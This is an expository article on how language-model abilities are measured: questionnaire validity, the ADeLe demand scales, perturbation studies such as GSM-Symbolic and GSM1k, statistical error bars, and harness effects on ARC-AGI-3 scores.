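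Several recent studies compare people with models on the same questionnaires, mostly to find out whether models could replace people in surveys. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 37 models questionnaires about work. Many of these have subscales that are supposed to measure separate things. In the models' answers, 67% of subscale pairs on average were too closely related to count as separate, compared with 4 of 12 pairs (33%) in people's answers.

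A common measure of how well two factor structures match is Tucker's φ. For loadings λ in one group and μ in the other, it is

φ = Σλμ / √(Σλ² × Σμ²)

A value of 1 means the loadings are proportional, and 0.85 or more usually counts as a fair match. The standard is lenient. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 in people and 0.5 each in models, φ is still 0.91, even though people's answers to the third item hardly depend on the factor.

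In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the median language model had a factor similarity of 0.82 with people, just below the usual threshold, while a sample of 100 people reached 0.97. The models' answers to different items were also too strongly correlated, typically at 0.36 compared with 0.22 among 263 people. Models' benchmark scores are closely correlated too, but the causes may be quite different.

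Models that imitate people can also miss part of the range of human answers. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared answers from people and from models playing fictional people on a questionnaire about skill with computers and mobile devices. On the computer items, 14.2% of people chose the lowest category every time, but none of the simulated people did. A test developer who relied on the models would conclude that the questionnaire needed only harder items, but the human answers show that it also needs easier ones. The two sets of answers largely agreed about which items fitted the scale poorly, so the models were still useful for finding those items.

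These studies are stronger evidence about surveys than about ability. A model that imitates an office worker badly may still be able to do the worker's job. The same limit applies to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which assessed 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk. Its title gives the main conclusion, but the paper warns against deciding that models have no stable dispositions. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong way to look for them. The study does not test whether mathematics or reasoning scores are also artifacts.

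### Rating what each question demands

DIF compares groups after they have taken a test. Another approach is to describe in advance what each question requires, then see which requirements a model fails to meet. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do this with ADeLe (annotated demand levels) in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026).

ADeLe does not use factor analysis to find abilities, because the factors depend on which models and benchmarks are included. Factors found in 2023, for example, may not describe the models of 2026. The *ADELE technical blog* also finds it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are uneven. This second objection is weaker because it overstates the conflict. Even when one factor explains 70% of the variance, models can still differ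 considerably in their particular strengths and weaknesses.

Zhou and colleagues instead chose 18 scales, drawing on research into people, animals and machines. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention, and modelling what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover other sources of difficulty. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared online or in textbooks and tests, so it helps account for contamination. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten easy additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but a test-taker who gets each one right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Separately from the 18 scales, the researchers also record how hard it is to guess the answer.

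ADeLe's scales are similar, but not identical, to the categories used for human abilities. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative for machines, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include both among their ten abilities. ADeLe also doesn't assume that people and models share a structure of abilities. It treats two scales as distinct if many conceivable tasks need a lot of one ability and little of the other, whether or not the two abilities are correlated in any actual group of people or models.

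Each scale has a written guide with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, and three example questions per level. GPT-4o used these guides to produce 289,944 ratings of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the paper's co-authors also rated a sample by hand. Their average agreement with one another was 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their eventual consensus was 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good. This shows that people and a model can apply the guides consistently, but raters who had not worked on the project would have been a harder test.

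The ratings can also be used to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues considered a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions covered a wide range of levels on that ability's scale and had an average level of at least 2. They considered it specific if the average stayed below 2 on the scales it was not meant to measure. No benchmark did well on both criteria. The questions in MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, varied mainly in how much attention it took to find the relevant details in a patient's record. The questions in a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning varied more in how much knowledge they required. A cut-off other than 2 would change some of these results, but the ratings show that a benchmark's name can poorly describe what makes its questions hard.

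### From demands to an ability profile

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge. They calculate the share the model gets right at each level of this demand and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3, so it has a better than even chance of answering correctly at level 4 and a worse than even chance at level 5.

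Unlike an average score, this number should not change when someone adds harder questions. Llama correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used for this curve. Repeating every level-5 question 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and its ability would still be 4.3. The number also does not depend on how other models perform, which makes it easier to compare models from different years.

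A model's scores on the 18 abilities form a profile that researchers can compare with the demands of a benchmark. One small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scores between 4.2 and 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. It gets 90.5% of the GSM8K word problems right, which typically require reasoning at levels 0 to 2. It gets 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition problems, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where the reasoning demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. It gets 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that require less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but a lot of scientific knowledge. All four benchmarks are presented as tests of reasoning, and the profile explains why someone could cite GSM8K to argue that the model reasons well or OlymMATH Hard to argue that it can't.

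Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds.

### Predicting success on new questions

A better test of the scales is to use them to predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program called a random forest on the demand ratings of some questions and the model's results on them. They then used the program to estimate the model's chance of success on other questions.

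They measured the program's accuracy by its AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of a correct answer to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question.

| New questions from | AUROC | Average error in the predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
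| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to make predictions from the full text of the questions. It did as well as the program that uses demand ratings on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and on new benchmarks it fell more than that of the demand-based program. Demand ratings are therefore more useful than question text for unfamiliar kinds of questions, where users most need a prediction. Still, the demand-based program's AUROC of 0.75 means that it ranks one pair in four wrongly.

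The result suggests that models' failures can be described in human terms, since people wrote the guides, people can understand them, and the ratings predict where models fail. It is weaker evidence that the 18 abilities exist inside the models. The random forest uses the demands of the questions and learns a separate rule for each model, which doesn't require the model to have anything corresponding to "logical reasoning". Some of its accuracy also comes from volume, atypicality and how easy the answer is to guess, which are not abilities. The predictions are good evidence that a model can do a kind of task, but no evidence that it does the task as a person would.

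GPT-4o's many roles in the study raise another doubt. It rated the demands, helped remove bad questions and was one of the two graders. It was also one of the 15 models tested, and the team dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because the graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o was the most predictable model, with an AUROC of 0.88, but this may partly be because the team kept questions on which its results were clear. Predictions were similarly accurate when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater, so the ratings do not seem to depend on one company's model.

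### Placing people on the scales

Ability levels can be compared across scales only if a level means the same thing on each. Otherwise, a model with an ability of 4 in logic and 3 in social understanding isn't necessarily better at logic. Zhou and colleagues tried to ensure this by linking each level to the share of people who could answer a question at that level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4.

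One of the paper's own examples does not fit the rule of thumb. In the Sally–Anne task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The paper suggests that this task may be level 4 for modelling other minds. That rule implies that one person in a thousand would answer correctly, but most five-year-olds do. The guide's levels are therefore not tied to the share of people who succeed, though they may still put social questions in a sensible order.

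Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, tested the rule with human results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, the question's level should be −log_B(p), so each step up in level divides that share by B. The original scales assume that B is always 10, but Romero and colleagues estimated it separately for different scales.

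| Scale | Estimated base | Success at level 2 divided by success at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed for all scales | 10 | 100 |
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 290 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 26 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | about 1 |

On the comprehension scale, people do about as well on supposedly harder questions as on easier ones. On the volume scale, each step is much harder than intended. Romero and colleagues leave the knowledge scale unchanged, but the difference between its assumed and estimated bases still compounds across levels. From level 1 to level 5, the assumed base implies that the number of people who succeed falls by a factor of 10,000, while the estimated base implies a factor of less than 700. For modelling other minds, the slope was negative, probably because the team had too few questions at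 the higher levels. A model that scores the same on two scales therefore does not necessarily rank equally high among people on both.

The new bases are also uncertain, because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate the worldwide success rate from one group's results and a description of its members. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of fairly uniform reasoning questions, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup.

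On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroup's unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment made the ranking of questions worse on the test with the most varied countries and content. It is also much easier to estimate a sample's results from a subgroup within it than to estimate the results of all living adults and children from a few countries' pupils. The evidence that no single base suits every scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular base in the table.

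### Limits of the ability profiles

The method for calculating an ability can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. For example, a model that is excellent at spatial reasoning but knows no law will fail a question that requires level 4 spatial reasoning and level 3 legal knowledge. Because the spatial demand is higher, the failure counts against spatial reasoning, and the question is left out of the calculation for legal knowledge. This matters little for a model whose abilities are all similar, but a profile would be most useful for models with uneven abilities.

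Choosing the scales also involves judgement. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every taxonomy of abilities depends on culture, partly because people must be able to understand it. They expect to add scales because the current ones cover only text and leave out much of what a model needs when it uses software, interprets images or works for hours on one project.

The questions are also too easy for the best current models. Few are above level 4, and OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study and now two years old, answered 84% of them correctly. When a model passes most questions at level 5, the data do not show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate of its ability depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Zhou and colleagues fix that shape partly by adding an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and giving it half the total weight. An ability of 7 is therefore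 largely an extrapolation. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but using them to measure the models of late 2026 would require questions at level 6 and above, and raters who can tell those levels apart.

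## Experiments that change the questions

The functional view of ability predicts that a model will do equally well on two questions that require the same abilities and knowledge, even if one has been online for years and the other was written yesterday. Researchers test this by changing the names, numbers or wording of a question without changing the abilities it requires. In experiments from 2024 and 2025, scores often fell after such changes, sometimes by more than half, and some researchers concluded that language models cannot reason. Researchers later traced much of the drop to small samples, larger numbers and ambiguous wording, though some of it was real.

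### One problem in three versions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on arithmetic problems like the one below. The third version is from the paper, and the first is the same problem without the extra clause.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
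| New numbers | The same, with 31 on Friday and 76 on Saturday | 31 + 76 + 62 = 169 |
| Irrelevant clause | The plain version, plus a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | Still 190 |

Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the extra clause changes nothing. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

A model might do well on the first version of a question and badly on the others for at least four reasons. It may have memorised the answer during training. It may depend on surface cues, for example by subtracting whenever a problem mentions something smaller. The changed versions may be harder, in which case people should also do worse on them. Or the drop may be due to chance, in which case it should disappear in a larger sample.

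### New problems that match the old ones

The most direct check for memorised answers is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators working for the data company Scale AI looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed, then dropped more to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 of 2,108 drafts make up a benchmark called GSM1k.

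The team also checked whether people could tell the two sets apart or found the new one harder. Nineteen annotators saw groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. A test with so few people could miss a slight difference, but it gives no sign that the new problems are harder.

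The worst models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Each set has more than 1,200 problems, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the Mistral family did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets. Vendrow and colleagues found that GSM8K also contains faulty questions. The second round of solving should have removed most such questions from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier, and the drop may slightly understate the true effect of preparation.

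Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorised answers caused the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K problems. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. The models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large drop but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have taught it what GSM8K solutions look like without showing it the test problems. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by collecting similar training examples, or by releasing whichever version of the model scores best on it.

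Most of the ability that GSM8K seemed to show was real, even in the models with large drops. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of the answers.

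Researchers can test coding the same way, with problems first published after a model's training ended. Scores on new problems of equal difficulty would show how many points models gained on SWE-bench Verified from having seen its solutions.

### Templates and irrelevant clauses

Writing problems by hand is slow, and it produces only one version of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which a program fills in the names and numbers. Each template has rules that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole number as the answer. With 50 versions of each template, GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 problems. The team also made harder sets by adding one or two conditions to each problem, such as a 25% discount on phone bills above $10. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds an irrelevant clause to each problem. (Programmers call an instruction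 that does nothing a "no-op".)

The team tested 25 models. Five of them show the range of results, as percentages of problems solved.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
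| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered the scores of 22 of the 25 models, though often only slightly. Changing the names alone had less effect than changing the numbers. Extra conditions sharply lowered the small models' scores but hardly affected o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Irrelevant clauses lowered every model's score. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem, without the clause, to the prompt did not help several of the models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

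### How much of the drop was chance or harder arithmetic

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) argues that the smaller drops may be chance, because each model's original score depends on only 100 problems. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the original problems, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 93% for its accuracy on such problems. Its score of 82.1% on the new versions lies inside that interval. In separate tests of each model, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. The results for all the models together gave weak evidence of a real decline.

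Two of those four significant results look like mistakes in the published table. It gives the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama3-8B the same score on the new problems (74.6%), although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points. The two versions of Gemma-7B also share a score on the new problems (25.6%) but differ by 17 points on the originals. Someone probably copied the figures from one row to the next.

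The new versions may also involve harder arithmetic. In one problem about toys, the original total was 62, but the template uses totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimates from Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy at addition that it would get all the sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. But for Llama3-8B the difference was only 0.8 points, and one template may not be typical of the other 99.

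Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors as an explanation and judged them unimportant. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If each problem took four calculations, that gap would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. They compared each original problem with its own variants, which is more sensitive than comparing two overall scores because some problems are much harder than others. Their full statistical model is

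ln(P/(1 − P)) = aₜ + β₁V + β₂γ

where P is the chance of a correct answer and aₜ is how easy template t is for the language model. V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so β₁ measures the drop. The last term, γ, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. The numbers 44 and 58 give a γ of about 3.4, while 440 and 580 give 5.4.

In the analysis without a term for large numbers, eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. (With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance.) Llama-3-8B was among the eight, which supports the suspicion that its apparent improvement was a copying mistake. The new versions generally contained larger numbers, and after Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight.

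Of the remaining drops, Phi-2's disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculations, so its problem was probably arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. But a drop that is not significant may still be real, particularly when the comparison depends on 100 original problems. All 20 models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

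In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. The critics treat each answer as a draw with a fixed chance of success. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a pupil who can do every primary-school problem and no high-school problem will score 50% on an evenly mixed test, even though no single answer depends on chance. Likewise, they argue, a model that understands a problem should solve it regardless of the names used. Gemma2-9B solved some problems but failed them when the names were changed. Because the team ran it without randomness, the new names must have changed the answers.

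This is good evidence that surface details affected the model, though average scores would not show the effect if the new errors and new successes cancelled out. It is weaker evidence that the model differs from people. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people would very rarely make mistakes on such easy problems, but they did not test this.

### Irrelevant clauses on the models of 2026

The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that the drop from irrelevant clauses was statistically significant for all 25 models, so chance cannot explain it. The wrong answers also follow a pattern. A model that answers 185 has subtracted the five small kiwis. It may have treated "smaller" as a cue for subtraction, or it may have treated every number as relevant, as many readers of school problems would.

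*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, tries to separate these possibilities. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp problems, so in March 2026 the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write irrelevant clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and approved only 117. On those 117 problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

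One approved clause mentions a bulk discount for customers who buy more than the customer in the problem does. One rejected clause says that the items cost €12 each last month, which leaves some doubt about which price to use. GPT-4o, a model from the original study, also lost almost no accuracy on the approved clauses, so the difference came from the choice of clauses rather than from two years of progress in AI.

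The filter is open to doubt because language models both wrote and judged the clauses. GPT-5.5 may be more likely to call a clause ambiguous if it tends to confuse language models, and the filter would then remove failures that the test should count. A second model approved 36% of the clauses, and the drop disappeared on those too, but the two judges agreed only weakly. A test with 117 problems could also miss a real drop of a few points.

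Ambiguity does not explain every error in the original study. In one problem, a customer buys school supplies, and the text includes today's prices and the fact that they were 10% lower last year. The task is to calculate what he should pay now, but o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

Irrelevant information may mislead people too. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists it among the flaws in exam questions that can keep well-prepared students from showing what they know. But neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor the LessWrong team gave their altered problems to people, so we can't tell from their results how many points schoolchildren would lose.

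Changing the names and numbers in a question no longer affects leading models much. The effect was already small for GPT-4o and o1-mini in 2024, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the benchmark without irrelevant clauses as saturated. But leading models still tend to use information that a question mentions for no clear reason. This matters in practice because customers' emails and patients' records are full of such details.

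### Medical questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each (in one case, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician found that 68 of the altered questions still had a defensible answer key. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions and wrote out their reasoning.

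Two reasoning models lost the fewest correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. The other four models lost much more. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. The losses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were 18, 23 and 25, but the paper's text and table disagree about which loss belongs to which model. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that in clinics they should only assist people who oversee them.

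Chance could plausibly explain only the smallest drop, DeepSeek-R1's. If the model lost six answers and gained none, an exact test gives a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce a result this uneven. If it lost seven and gained one, the probability is 7%. Chance is not a serious explanation for the drops in models that lost 18 or more of 68 answers.

Memorised answers may have contributed, since MedQA has been public for years and a model that has memorised "Reassurance" can no longer choose it. But the altered question is also harder even without memorisation. A test-taker can answer the original by recognising one good option or picking the best of several doubtful ones. To choose "None of the other answers", the test-taker must be confident that every other option is wrong. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, and a second-best step can look acceptable once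 the best one is missing.

Studies of students confirm that this format is harder. *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing* reports that students did worse when "none of the above" was the correct answer, although the questions still separated strong from weak students just as well. A mathematical analysis, *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, also predicts more errors, in line with nearly all published experiments. The size of the effect in people is less clear. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* cites a study of 20 college-level tests in which such questions were only slightly harder than average. If that is typical, the format's difficulty alone would not explain a model's loss of 38 percentage points. But that study compared different questions, not two versions of the same one, and Bedi and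 colleagues did not give their questions to doctors or students.

The design also lacks a useful control, questions where "None of the other answers" is offered but wrong. The option was correct in all 68 altered questions, so a model that always chose it would score 100% without any medical knowledge. A model that has the knowledge but has learned that this option is rarely right would do badly. The control would have shown how much of the drop came from such a habit. Students also use this surface cue, but relying on it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a patient, because treating a patient doesn't involve a list of answer options.

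### Languages that no model has seen

An altered exam question still resembles the original, so a model may be able to answer it with familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead described invented languages in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that recombines pieces of its training text without regard to meaning. They tested a strong version of the stochastic parrot idea, which holds that word statistics and similar surface patterns explain everything a model does.

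The models were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with its reasoning mode on and off. The prompts described the rules of each language but gave no examples of it. Each model produced 50 outputs per task.

The first group of tasks uses pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might repeat such pairs only because they are in the prompt, so the team compared three conditions. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary English story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but asked for an ordinary story. In the third, the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median percentage of the stories' letter pairs that came from the rare list, after the team removed comments and other extra text.

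| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |

Listing the pairs had a small effect, but telling the models to use them had a very large one, so the models were responding to what the prompt asked for, not just to the letters in it. The basic Llama model barely used the rare pairs even when told to (0.04%), and this result was not reliably different from the effect of only listing them.

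In another group of tasks, models had to add a second, irrelevant verb to each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". All the models produced such double verbs. When the instructions stressed that the second verb should be unrelated to the first, the two verbs were less similar in meaning.

The last group required translation into a language with its own vocabulary, word endings and word order. In the harder of two versions, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On the easier version, every model's answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were, and some models produced exact matches. On the harder version, only some models did better than random strings, though there were again some exact matches. An answer can be closer than a random string just by having roughly the right form, so the exact matches are much stronger evidence.

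Memorised answers are very unlikely to explain the results. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 characteristic strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also checked whether simple word statistics from such collections would predict the start of a correct translation. The statistics did so for only one of 12 prompts.

The results are strong evidence against the claim that models can only reuse surface patterns. They also show that surface patterns still influence the models, since even an irrelevant list of letter pairs affected the stories. A model that writes fluent English and translates well between real languages can fail to apply a translation system that the prompt fully describes. Its scores on ordinary language benchmarks would not predict this failure. Zimmerman and colleagues present their findings as proof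 that some abstraction through meaning exists in these models, not that the models understand language as people do. They did not give the tasks to people, who might also struggle to translate into a language after reading a single description of it.

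## The same model under different test conditions

Testers can also keep the questions the same and change how they give them to the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with one harness and 70.3% with another. Prompt layout, luck, reasoning time and tools can also change a score. Some of these effects are a few points, which a margin of error can cover, while others are large enough to change what the score means.

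### Prompt format and option order

A language model's predictions depend on everything in the prompt, including details a person would ignore, such as a dash in place of a colon after the word "Answer". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed only this kind of formatting in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

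That is a worst case for an old model, and the grading may cause much of the effect. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including some from OpenAI and Google, with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the variation in scores to grading methods that compare letter probabilities or accept only one answer format. Scores varied much less between templates when a language model judged the content of the answers.

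The order of the answer options can change a model's score if the model favours one letter. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the items and picks C for the rest. It scores 85% if the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, 80% if C is never correct, and 100% if C is always correct. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes, such as reordering the options or reading the answer in a different way, moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking. Shuffling the options separately for each item removes most of the advantage of favouring one letter.

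### How much a score varies by chance

A score of 80% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that on either side, or about 5.5 points, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool of similar items probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%.

This interval allows for luck in which items the test contains and luck in the model's partly random output. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to separate the two. If x is the model's chance of answering a given item correctly, then

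variance of the score = (variance of x + average of x(1 − x)) / n

Suppose the model always solves 140 of the 200 items, never solves 20, and solves the other 40 half the time. If x is the model's chance of solving an item, the average of x(1 − x) is 0.05 and the variance of x is 0.11. If testers repeat the same 200 items and the company has not changed the model, their scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.05/200), or 1.6 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the 0.05 to 0.005, but the standard error only falls from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Reducing it much further would take more items.

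The simple formula also assumes the items are independent. If the 200 items are 40 reading passages with five questions each, a model that misreads a passage may miss all five. The formula for repeated runs of one chatbot, n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), also applies here. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 items carry as much information as 67 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 4.9 points. Miller found that allowing for such clusters can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. The levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game also form a cluster, because a player who works out the rules on one level can use them on the next.

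Comparisons between two models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose model A solves 160 of the 200 items and model B solves 170, a lead of 5 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the lead would be 3.8 points and its 95% interval would run from −2.4 to 12.4. But both took the same test, so a tester can look at the items on which they differ. Suppose A alone solves b = 5 items and B alone solves c = 15. The standard error is then

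√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(20 − 0.5)/200 ≈ 2.2 points

The interval now runs from 0.7 to 9.3, so B is probably better. Miller reports that leading models' results on the same questions correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, so a paired comparison like this usually narrows the interval. But it requires results for each question, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

A margin of error this size could not explain a 30-point gap. ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded to run his tests. A model sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline,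 so 70.3% is not the share of games solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses, under which an earlier version of the model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% and 99.9%. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward any notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features that each company designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue.

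OpenAI had studied the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to interpret the game again every turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

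ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with six reasoning budgets, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. Longer reasoning gives the model more computation and lets it build on intermediate results.

| Reasoning budget | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
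| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
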